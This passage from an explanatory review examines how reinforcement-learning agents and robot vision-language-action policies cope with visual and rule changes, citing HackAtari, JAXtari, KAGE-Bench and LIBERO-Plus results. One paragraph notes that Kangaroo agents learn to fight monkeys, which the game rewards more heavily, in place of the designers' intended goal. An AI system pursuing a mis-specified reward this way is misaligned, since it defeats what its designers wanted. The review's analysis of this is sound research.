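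The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for technical trouble, incomplete sessions or a clear loss of interest. That leaves eight or nine people per game, so the averages are imprecise. In the altered Frostbite, the 95% interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, 11 by a large margin. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the extra police cars chase the player but each robbery is worth more. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, since most people's scores had already fallen between practice and the first test, or had learned a safe route that the new maze did not have.

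The changes in score can obscure how well people played. In Boxing, their average rose from −2.75 to −0.93 when the player turned red. That is an improvement of about 53% by the formula above, but both averages are below a random agent's score, which is around 1 in both versions. In Pong, people averaged −12 against the lazy opponent and PPO averaged −15. PPO's score fell much further because it had played far better before the change, while people had barely learned the game and had little skill to lose.

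Blüml and colleagues deliberately avoided professional players, because someone good at video games in general might do well on a variation without adapting anything learned from the original. This was sensible, but a loss of skill is hard to measure in amateurs with half an hour of practice. The comparison is more convincing in Frostbite, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Riverraid, where people scored thousands of points in the altered game and most agents scored few or none.

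### Does failing an easier game reveal a shortcut?

If an agent fails a harder version of a game, the extra difficulty may be the cause. Blüml and colleagues therefore mainly test simplifications, which they define as variations on which people keep or improve their scores. They argue that an agent with the right skills would also keep its score, so one that fails must have learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons.

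Ms. Pac-Man is a problem for the paper's definition of a simplification, because the paper counts the new maze as one even though people's scores fell by about a third.

A larger difficulty is that a game can become easier for people without becoming easier to learn from reward. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on several variations, which makes it possible to check this:

| Variation | Original agent, original game | Original agent, variation | Agent trained on the variation |
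|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, PPO could learn the variation, so the original agents failed because of what they had learned before. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the easier version scored nothing. Without monkeys to punch, the kangaroo has to climb a long way before it gets much reward, and PPO never discovered that climbing is rewarded. In the original game, fighting the monkeys yields 4.5 times as much reward as the official goal of rescuing the baby kangaroo. An agent that fights has learned the behaviour that was rewarded instead of the one the designers intended, but it need not have misread the picture or relied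 on a spurious cue.

People also cope better because they have prior experience. They know that a parked car won't run them over and that a red ball is still a ball. An agent that has seen one colour scheme for 200 million frames has no evidence that colour is irrelevant. Blüml and colleagues largely accept this point and base their recommendation on it. They argue that reward alone is not enough and that agents need some of the assumptions people bring to a new game, such as that the world is divided into objects. They use "intelligence" in their title to mean only the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

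The test also favoured people. They could learn during the 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' policies were fixed. People always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice. On an example instruction screen for Freeway, players could also read that all cars had stopped. In the small 2024 study, human scores in Freeway rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when the cars turned black. A new colour shouldn't make the game easier, so practice or chance must explain that gain. Having half the players start with the altered version would have shown how much practice matters. Practice probably doesn't account for the fivefold gains in Kangaroo and Frostbite.

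The choice of variations matters too. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. The results therefore show that such failures exist, but not how often a simplification causes one. Freeway has two versions with stopped cars, and they give opposite rankings:

| Where the cars stop | DQN | C51 | PPO | MDQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
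| Preset positions (the version people played) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 35 |
| At the edge | 6 | 34 | 39 | 40 | 11 |

PPO and MDQN scored higher with the cars stopped at the edge than in the original game. An agent that has learned to wait for a gap may wait forever behind a parked car, but cross at once if the car has stopped out of the way. Testing only one of these versions would lead to the wrong conclusion about several algorithms.

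Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no common difficulty scale, which makes the size of a drop in performance hard to interpret. They also warn that researchers may tune agents to these particular changes. They address this by using many variations per game. An agent that trains only on the original game and then handles all the variations has probably learned the intended task.

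### New versions in 2026

HackAtari writes to a game's memory, so it can change only what is stored there. It cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari*, which lets researchers change any rule or image. The games also run much faster, and PPO can train for 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under an hour. That makes it practical to vary colours and rules during training.

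The tests in *JAXtari* broadly confirm the earlier findings. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse on most variations. In several games, the agents failed when just the images of the objects changed and the gameplay stayed the same.

The paper is more cautious about what such drops mean, acknowledging that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best policy. It recommends reporting results separately for visual changes, rule changes, reward changes and simplifications. For example, one variation of the shooting game Beamrider in its collection hides the upper two thirds of the screen behind fog, which removes information any player would want.

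*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the earlier study, found a much smaller drop for pixel-based agents. PPO lost only 7% on HackAtari variations of ten games. The agents had trained on 40 million frames, a fifth of the earlier amount, and the selection of games was different. The study also summarised its results with an interquartile mean (IQM), which can hide complete failures. Because the two studies' results differ so much, no single average should be quoted as the effect of simplifying Atari games.

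Their main experiment concerns agents that receive lists of objects. Such lists usually give positions on the screen, so a cauldron five pixels to the right of the player looks like a new situation at every height. Derstroff and colleagues subtract the player's position and velocity from those of every object, which makes all these situations look the same. They tried this with a simple network and with a transformer, which can weigh each object separately:

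| Agent | Loss on HackAtari variations | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, positions relative to the player | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, positions relative to the player | 4% | about 1% |

Trimming part of the empty border shifted everything on the screen by the same amount without hiding anything. This ruined the performance of the pixel-based agent that had coped well with the HackAtari variations. The shift could not affect the agents that used relative positions, because subtracting the player's position cancels it out.

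The method depends on a suitable reference object. In a simulated game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured relative to the player, but only 0.7 when they were measured relative to an irrelevant moving object. The method also assumes perfect object detection. In the Atari tests, the positions again came from the console's memory, so recolouring could not have affected them.

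## One visual change at a time: KAGE-Bench

Many HackAtari variations change the rules as well as the picture. For KAGE-Bench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Cherepanov and colleagues wrote one simple game whose rules never change. In each of 34 tests, they altered one aspect of the picture between training and testing.

### A game built for changing the picture

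The game is a two-dimensional platformer in which a character runs to the right and jumps up steps in the ground. At each moment the agent receives one colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and can press any combination of left, right and jump. It has no memory and sees no earlier frames, so it must decide when to jump from a single image. The agent learns with PPO and a small convolutional network.

An episode always lasts 500 steps, and the character moves one pixel per step. The agent succeeds if it covers at least 490 pixels, so it can lose only about ten steps. Nothing ends the episode early, so an agent fails only by spending too long stuck or going the wrong way.

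The reward at each step has four parts:

- 0.2 points for every pixel of new ground
- −0.1 points for the passing of time
- −10 points for pressing jump
- −5 points if the character's horizontal position does not change.

A perfect run earns about 100 points for distance and loses 50 for time. If it includes six jumps, it loses another 60, for a return of −10. The best agents averaged about −9, so a slightly negative return is very good.

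The game runs entirely on a graphics processor, which can simulate up to 33 million steps per second across 65,536 copies of the game. Training is much slower, at about 52,000 steps per second, because the network has to process the images and learn from them. Cherepanov and colleagues were still able to do ten training runs for each of the 34 pairs, which took about 500 hours of processor time in total.

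### Why a new picture amounts to a new policy

The theorem behind KAGE-Bench concerns the link between the hidden state and the action. Together, the renderer and the policy give a probability for each action in each state, which Cherepanov and colleagues call the induced state policy:

probability of action *a* in state *s* = sum over all images *o* of (probability that the renderer draws *o* in *s*) × (probability that the policy chooses *a* on seeing *o*)

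Suppose the game has just two states, a step ahead and flat ground, and that the trained policy jumps with these probabilities:

| | Black background | Purple background |
|---|---|---|
| Step ahead | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Flat ground | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In training the background is always black, so the induced policy jumps with probability 0.9 at a step and 0.1 on the flat. In the test, the renderer draws each frame with a purple background three quarters of the time and a black one otherwise. The induced probabilities become:

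step ahead: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375

flat ground: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325

Suppose the agent gets a point for jumping at a step or for running on the flat, and that both states are equally common whatever it does. Its average score per move is 0.9 in training and ½ × 0.375 + ½ × 0.675 = 0.525 in the test. A second agent that reads the hidden state instead of an image, and jumps with probability 0.375 at a step and 0.325 on the flat, would also score 0.525. Changing the background therefore has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy with a different one in an unchanged game.

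By the theorem, this holds for any policy without memory. The two agents produce the same distribution over whole sequences of states and actions, so their returns, success rates and distances all match. The proof works step by step. At each step, averaging over images gives the same action probabilities, and the rules produce the next state from the current state and action alone.

The proof assumes that the renderer draws each image afresh from the current state. Some KAGE-Bench settings instead pick one background at random and keep it for the whole episode. The theorem then applies to each background separately, and the overall score is the average over backgrounds.

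The theorem traces every gap to how the policy responds to the new images, but it doesn't show that the agent could have avoided it. A renderer that hides the steps would also induce a worse policy, so testers still have to check Irpan and Song's sufficient-information condition for each test.

### Six groups of changes

Cherepanov and colleagues sorted the 34 pairs into six groups:

- **Filters** alter pixels across the image, for instance by changing the hue or adding noise.
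- **Effects** add glowing points of light.
- **Layout** recolours the ground from cyan to red. Despite its name, the shape of the ground stays the same.
- **Background** changes what is behind the game.
- **Distractors** add other characters or moving shapes.
- **Agent appearance** changes how the player's character looks.

KAGE-Bench describes each pair as differing in exactly one parameter. One pair doesn't quite fit that description because it changes both colour and shape, from a teal circle to a pink line.

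| Group | Pairs | Training success | Test success | Relative gap in success | Relative gap in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

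The training scores are below 100% mainly because some runs never learned the game. Many pairs have a training success of 90% with a standard error of 10 points, or 80% with a standard error of 13, which is what ten runs give when one or two always fail and the rest always succeed. Luck matters a lot, since all nine filter pairs train in the same setting, "no filters", yet their training success ranges from 60% to 100%. The relative gap is useful here because a run that fails in both settings lowers both averages and mostly cancels out.

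The order of the groups in the table is less meaningful than it looks, because each group's average depends on which pairs it includes. In the background group, five pairs have relative gaps of 92% or more and the other five have gaps below 19%, so no pair is close to the average of 53.3%. Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately kept some easy pairs to check that agents had learned the game, and including more of them would have lowered the group's average. The layout group has only one pair.

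Changing how the character looks can lower success considerably, although Cherepanov and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for ICML that it "barely matters". When a teal circle became a teal line, success fell from 70% to 49%. The summary's claim does hold for a skeleton that becomes a clown, where the relative gap was 8.3%.

### Colour, noise and look-alikes

Individual pairs are more informative than the groups:

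| Change | Training success | Test success | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue turned by 180° | 86% | 1% | 98.8% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 2% | 98.0% |
| Four points of light | 89% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Seven shapes identical to the character | 75% | 6% | 92.0% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 90% | 13% | 85.6% |
| Coarser pixels | 67% | 44% | 34.3% |
| Bystanders of 27 kinds, fixed in the scene | 80% | 80% | 0.0% |

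Rotating the hue by 180° replaces every colour with its opposite on the colour wheel, so cyan ground becomes red. The layout pair changes only the ground from cyan to red, and agents still succeeded 32% of the time. The new colours elsewhere in the picture probably cause much of the further drop in success under the full hue rotation.

These colour changes did far more harm than the mild ones in the Distracting Control Suite, but they are also far stronger. Some may also remove information. The filter that removes colour turns each pixel into a grey as bright as its brightest channel, so pure red, pure cyan and white all become white. Two objects that differed only in colour could then look the same. The contrast filter multiplies each value's distance from mid-grey by 128, which pushes almost every channel to zero or its maximum. Agents succeeded 8% of the time with this filter.

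The noise changes at every step and has a standard deviation of 100 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel of brightness 100 falls between 0 and 200 about two thirds of the time. The harmless noise in the 2018 maze test was presumably much weaker.

The distractor pairs suggest that agents were most easily misled by things that resembled their own character and stayed in view. When the character was a skeleton, other skeletons fixed in the scene caused a relative gap of only 1.4%. When the other skeletons moved with the camera, the gap was 31.4%, and with a mixture of 27 kinds of figure it was 14.4%. Seven copies of the player's teal circle caused an even larger gap.

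The look-alike test may also be unfair to this agent. A single image does not show which of eight identical circles the agent controls, although the character's position on the ground gives a clue. An agent that saw several frames could compare the circles' movements with its own actions. Cherepanov and colleagues also varied the number of look-alikes from none to eleven, and success declined as the number rose.

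### Black backgrounds and coloured ones

The background pairs give the clearest evidence on what training should include.

| Training background | Test background | Training success | Test success | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 90% | 6% | 93.3% |
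| One picture | Another picture | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 77% | 78% | −1.3% |

The second and third rows are the best comparison because the agents in both were tested on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, which none of them had seen in training. Agents trained on black almost never succeeded, while agents trained on three other colours succeeded about two thirds of the time. Training on three colours was apparently enough for the agents in most runs to learn that the background colour doesn't matter.

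The number of backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, because training on a single picture also prepared agents well for a different one. A picture contains many colours and textures, which slide past behind the character as the camera moves, so it may offer more variety than a single flat colour.

Black may also be an especially poor choice of training background. The network receives black pixels as zeros, so the background adds nothing to the first layer's output, whatever the weights are. Training therefore doesn't push the weights to cancel out a coloured background. When the background turns purple, every filter in that layer receives a new signal from most of the image. A test that trained agents on plain red alone would help to separate this effect from the lack of variety, but KAGE-Bench doesn't include one.

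Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents on black, then tested them on black and white, then on black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. Success fell each time they added a colour, but the graph of this result is easy to misread. Each episode has only one colour, and the colours are equally common, so an agent that always succeeds on black and always fails on everything else would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. The curve can therefore fall because more failures are included in the average, even if no added colour is harder than the last. Cherepanov and colleagues say readers should interpret the curves this way.

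### Nearly finishing, and finishing without looking

Under filters, agents covered only 11.7% less distance, but their success rate fell from 83% to 11%. The drop was so large because a run had to reach 490 pixels to count as a success, which is close to the length of a perfect run. When the colour was removed, the average distance fell from 499 to 436 pixels, and only 2% of runs succeeded. The agents still ran and got over most of the steps, but they were too slow, losing more than the ten or so time steps they could spare. With a finishing line at 400 pixels, many of these runs might have counted as successes. Cherepanov and colleagues say they did not tune the line to exaggerate the gaps.

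With random colour changes at every step, the average distance rose from 407 to 421 pixels even though success fell from 80% to 7%. Two of the ten runs had evidently never learned the game. The other eight must each have covered at least 490 pixels in the training setting, so these two averaged at most 76 there. In the test they averaged at least 105, even if the other eight all covered the full 500. The colour changes seem to have made the two failed agents move further, which offset the distance lost by the other eight.

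Returns can also mislead because two visual changes can reduce return by similar amounts but have very different effects on success. Recolouring the ground reduced agents' return by 161 points and their success rate from 86% to 32%. Replacing one background picture with another reduced return by 170 points, but success fell only from 94% to 85%.

Success rates can also be misleading. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a fixed policy that ignores the image and presses right and jump at every step. It succeeded 59% of the time, so a success rate of 50% or 60% doesn't prove that an agent is using the image. The fixed policy's return was about −5,000, almost all of it from 500 penalties for jumping. That was worse than the −3,892 of an agent that pressed buttons at random and never succeeded. Success and return therefore have to be read together.

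In 25 of the 34 altered settings, the trained agents succeeded less often than the fixed policy, which doesn't use the image at all. The agents had learned to avoid losing points by jumping only when they saw a need to. Once they could no longer read the image, this habit probably left them standing in front of steps that a constantly jumping character would have cleared.

### The best of about five checkpoints

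Each training run lasts 25 million steps. At regular intervals, Cherepanov and colleagues save a checkpoint of the current policy and test it for 128 episodes in both the training setting and the altered one. Their published configuration implies about five checkpoints per run. For each run, they record the highest value of each measure separately for each setting, then average these values over the ten runs.

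An invented run shows the consequences:

| Checkpoint | Success in training setting | Success in altered setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 12% |

The benchmark would record success rates of 100% in the original setting and 50% in the altered one, a relative gap of 50%, although no single checkpoint achieved both. Choosing the policy with the best training score would give checkpoint 4, which succeeds 10% of the time in the altered setting. The final policy succeeds 12% of the time there. Knowing to pick checkpoint 2 would require testing in the altered setting first, and that policy succeeds only 80% of the time in the original setting.

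The recorded test score is therefore an upper bound on what one can expect from an agent in use. Cherepanov and colleagues chose an upper bound to find out whether a method can close a gap at any point in training, and to avoid results that depend on an arbitrary choice of checkpoint. This makes their reports of collapse more convincing, since if the best checkpoint succeeds 1% of the time after a hue shift, no other checkpoint did better. It also supports the finding about distance, because the checkpoint that travelled furthest can't have had a higher success rate than the recorded maximum. The small gaps are less certain, because a change of background picture that looks harmless at the best checkpoint may do more damage at the last one.

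Picking the highest of several noisy measurements also inflates a score, because, as Agarwal and colleagues explain, it overestimates the true maximum on average. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all five checkpoints, the best of five tests with 128 episodes each would average about 55%. That five-point difference is negligible beside a fall from 86% to 1%, but it could change the result of a close comparison between two methods.

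Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, measured how much the choice of checkpoint affects results for a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. They compared each run's best checkpoint, out of about 20, with the average of its last five. Over nine tasks, the best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the method. On closing a dishwasher, one method averaged 97.0% at its best checkpoints and 27.2% over the last five. On moving a plate, the imitation-learning method ACT led Diffusion Policy by 70.0% to 67.3% at their best checkpoints but trailed it by 60.1% to 61.7% over the last five. Zhang and colleagues report the average of the last five because they can fix that rule in advance.

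The last policy is not always a fair choice either. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy's performance rises and falls during training on simulated control tasks in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that common selection methods can choose a policy that performs much worse than the best one, and they recommend using separate validation tests to choose it, within a limit on computation. For a test of visual robustness, the validation images would have to differ from both the training and the test images. For example, one could choose a policy by its success on teal backgrounds and then report its success on purple ones.

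### What augmentation repaired

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried data augmentation on eight of the hardest pairs. The version that worked covers parts of the training images with randomly coloured patches, and otherwise uses the same PPO algorithm. Every run then learned the original game, with a training success of 100% on all eight pairs. Success in the altered settings improved on seven of them, but mostly remained low:

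| Change | Test success, plain PPO | Test success, coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the character | 6% | 34% |
| Four points of light | 4% | 23% |
| Maximum brightness | 4% | 16% |
| Hue turned by 180° | 1% | 3% |
| Cyan ground to red ground | 32% | 4% |

Agents trained with patches also lost much less return when tested on new backgrounds. With a purple background, for instance, they averaged −261, compared with −1,489 for plain PPO.

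The exception is the recoloured ground, where augmentation did serious harm. The agents may have learned to ignore blocks of unfamiliar colour, since the patches never mattered in training, and so ignored the red ground too. An average over the eight pairs would have hidden this harm.

Four other methods that crop or shift images learned almost nothing, with a training success of about 1%. They were CURL, DrQ, SVEA, and PPO with images randomly cropped and then enlarged. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these alterations disturb the on-screen positions an agent needs to time its jumps, and some of their example crops cut out the character altogether.

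This explanation fits the first method best. PPO learned the game with coloured patches but failed with crops, and enlarging a crop changes the apparent distance to the next step. A plain shift doesn't change this distance, because it moves the character and the step together. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also use a different kind of learning algorithm from PPO, which alone might have stopped them from learning. Testing this would require running them in the game without cropping or shifting. Because they never learned the original game, their failures don't show whether they are robust.

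### How far the ranking carries over

KAGE-Bench shows which visual changes hurt the performance of one kind of agent in one game. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study with the same PPO agent, looking for a range of mild and severe gaps. The average gap therefore depends partly on their selection, and they warn against reading the order of the groups as a universal ranking. The order might differ for an agent that has a memory or sees several frames. The benchmark does not include changes of camera angle.

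Robot experiments that change one factor at a time have found a different order of difficulty. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), a policy trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting and 80.6% with new objects in view. New table textures and camera positions were harder. The study attributes the small effect of backgrounds to the robot's training data, which already contained many of them. This is consistent with the difference between black and coloured backgrounds in KAGE-Bench. In both cases, how much a change hurts depends on what the agent saw in training as well as on the change itself.

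Testing one factor at a time also does not measure the effect of several changes together. In the Distracting Control Suite, combined changes hurt performance more than expected from their separate effects. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, some combinations, including new lighting with new objects, were easier than the harder of the two changes alone. KAGE-Bench's game can combine any of its 93 settings, but the benchmark's 34 standard pairs do not test such combinations.

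## Robot policies built on vision-language models and tuned by reinforcement learning

The agents in KAGE-Bench learned only from one game, and those trained on a black background had never seen a purple one. Many robot policies now start from a network already trained on huge numbers of ordinary photographs, in which light, colours and backgrounds vary. This helps, and PIE-G, which also started from such a network, led two of RL-ViGen's task families. But new lighting, a blurred image or a moved camera can still make the robot policies fail. Further training by reinforcement learning raises their success in both familiar and altered scenes, but does little by itself to shrink the gap between the two.

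### From photographs to arm movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually train one in three stages:

1. A network learns from images and text, for example by captioning pictures and answering questions about them.
2. The network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations from many robots and tasks.
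3. The developers fine-tune it for a particular robot or task, either on more demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning.

OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, uses a language model to control a robot arm. Its image encoders turn the picture into tokens, the units a language model processes. The language model combines these with the instruction and produces one token for each dimension of the movement. Each of these output tokens stands for one of 256 equal steps within that dimension's usual range. If the hand normally moves between −2.56 and 2.56 cm along one axis, each step covers 0.02 cm. π0 and its successor π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a sequence of movements.

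Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a correct action for every recorded image but, unlike reinforcement learning, never makes it recover from its own mistakes. Neither method specifies which parts of the image matter.

### What pretraining leaves unsolved

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy with no pretraining. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms. Its visual tests change the colours and textures of objects, the table or the background, alter the lighting or camera position, or add distractors. Both models learned by imitation only, from 100 unaltered demonstrations per task.

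| Robot and measure | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One arm, success without changes | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| One arm, average drop from visual changes | 28.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Two arms, success without changes | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| Two arms, average drop from visual changes | 29.1 points | 9.9 points |

The drops cover only tasks on which a model succeeded at least 10% of the time, so they can't be divided by the success rates above them. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference, as Morgan and colleagues suggest, but π0.5 also started with a lower success rate, which limited how far it could fall. Its image encoder is also larger, with about 400 million parameters compared with about 11 million in ACT's. Training π0.5's own network from random weights would be a cleaner test of the effect of pretraining.

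Pretraining alone is not enough to make a robot policy robust to visual changes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA on simulated household tasks. The policy succeeded 76.5% of the time in the original scenes and 4.4% of the time with new lighting.

Fine-tuning may undo some of what pretraining provides. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA by imitation alone on demonstrations for a UR5 robot arm. The model soon predicted the recorded actions perfectly, but its accuracy depended only weakly on the images. Its behaviour also changed on examples used earlier to check the pretrained model. High accuracy on recorded demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a policy uses the camera well.

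One response is to freeze the pretrained part of the model. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this with π0.5 in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, because fine-tuning the whole model on their few demonstrations caused severe overfitting. With that part frozen, the model learned the demonstrated tasks well, but when asked to apply a skill it had practised on one object to a second object, it usually repeated the movement it had learned for the second object.

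### Lighting, background, noise and camera position

LIBERO-Plus changes one factor at a time, as KAGE-Bench does. Four of its seven factors concern the picture:

- **Lighting** changes the light's colour and direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.
- **Background** changes the textures of the room and the work surface.
- **Noise** adds blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass. It does not include the random pixel noise of the 2018 maze.
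- **Camera** moves the outside camera up to twice as far away, swings it around the scene, or turns it by 2° to 10°.

Here are the success rates of six of the ten models, in per cent:

| Model | Final training | Original | Lighting | Background | Noise | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Imitation | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
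| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | Imitation | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 16.8 |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 15.8 |
| π0-FAST | Imitation | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 66.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | Reinforcement learning | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 58.3 |

Across all ten models, the average drop was 23 points for background, 30 for lighting, 40 for noise and 62 for camera. Five of the ten are OpenVLA or direct descendants of it, so these averages are weak evidence about VLAs in general. The ranking of the four changes also depends on how strong each one is. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, but some camera positions lie within a cone of up to 75° around the original one.

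OpenVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera started from the same pretrained model, and both use only external camera views. Under new lighting, OpenVLA's success rate was 4.4% and the OFT version's was 68.2%. The OFT version predicts several movements at once, as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and is fine-tuned differently. Such choices can evidently matter as much for robustness as pretraining.

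A camera on the robot's wrist also helps. Adding one raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 18 percentage points under new lighting, 25 with noise and 43 with a moved outside camera. The wrist camera stays close to the object, and the camera test moves only the outside camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero, which shows that these models relied on visual input.

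Adding objects to the table did little harm to several models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, but moving the target harmed them much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects usually are. A policy that reaches for a memorised place may seem robust to distractors because its actions depend little on what is on the table.

#### A model that ignored almost everything except the camera

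The contrast between photometric changes and camera changes was sharpest in Tsagkas and colleagues' own model, w²VLA, which was trained only by imitation. It predicts the robot's next movements from its recent positions, using first a heatmap of where the target object is in the image and then a description of the skill to perform. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded 88.6% of the time in the original scenes. Its success rate fell by 1.6 percentage points with new lighting, 1.1 with new backgrounds and 0.5 with noise, but by 78.8 with a moved camera.

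The heatmap explains both results. New lighting does not move the target within the image, so the heatmap stays the same. Moving the camera shifts the target to another part of the image, but the model learned which arm movement goes with each part from only one viewpoint. Tsagkas and colleagues propose using depth measurements and the camera's known location to convert the heatmap into positions in the room.

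The losses in this test were small partly because the simulator supplied the outline of the target object, which lighting and blur could not disturb. It did so because the usual method of finding the object failed on some of the simulated objects. Similarly, the Atari agents that received object positions from the console's memory were robust partly because of that input.

π0.5 had no such help. In results that Tsagkas and colleagues quote from another study, it succeeded 96.9% of the time in the original LIBERO scenes and lost about 1 point with new lighting, 2 with new backgrounds, 10 with noise and 25 with a moved camera. Its predecessor π0 had lost far more to the camera.

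#### Training on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied lighting, backgrounds, noise, cameras, instructions and extra objects. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with noise. The training conditions were close to the test conditions but not identical; camera angles, for instance, differed by 5°. The models can learn to cope with these changes, but the result doesn't show that they would cope with a kind of change missing from training.

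The benchmark grades its 10,030 test tasks by model results instead of by the strength of the change. All four reference models solved the level 1 tasks, and none solved the level 5 tasks. The levels help compare new models, but a level 5 lighting test does not necessarily have stranger lighting than a level 1 test. Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that, as in the Distracting Control Suite, the pairs did more harm than expected from their separate effects.

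### Reinforcement learning compared with more demonstrations

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of fine-tuning most directly, in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They trained OpenVLA to pick up an object with a simulated arm and put it on a yellow plate. One version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Success had levelled off at about that number of demonstrations, so a shortage of them does not explain this version's results.

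The other version learned with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in KAGE-Bench. It first imitated 140 demonstrations, because OpenVLA initially did poorly on the task, and then learned from its own attempts. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object, and 1 for placing it on the plate. Training for both versions varied the objects, their positions and the look of the table, using 16 objects and 16 tables.

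The zero-shot tests covered vision, semantics and execution. The vision tests used five new tables or blended textures into the image. One pair of texture tests covered only the object, plate and arm, and another covered the whole image. Each pair had a weak version, in which the texture made up 30% of the blend, and a strong version, in which it made up 50%. The texture's size and position changed at every step. Liu and colleagues call the whole-image pair "noise", but it works like the random overlays in Hansen and Wang's training images. The semantics tests used new objects, plates and wording, and the execution tests changed starting positions or moved the object during the episode.

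| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Relative drop, imitation | Relative drop, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| *Vision:* new tables | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Weak texture on objects and arm | 71.9% | 83.3% | 8% | 11% |
| Strong texture on objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
| Weak texture on whole image | 70.8% | 85.4% | 9% | 9% |
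| Strong texture on whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| *Semantics:* new objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| *Execution:* new starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable on vision, but this is true only of their relative drops in performance, which averaged 18% for both across the five vision tests. The version tuned by reinforcement learning scored higher in every test, by 7 to 16 points. But it was already 16 points ahead in the training conditions, so its lead in the altered scenes reflects greater skill at the task, not greater tolerance of visual changes.

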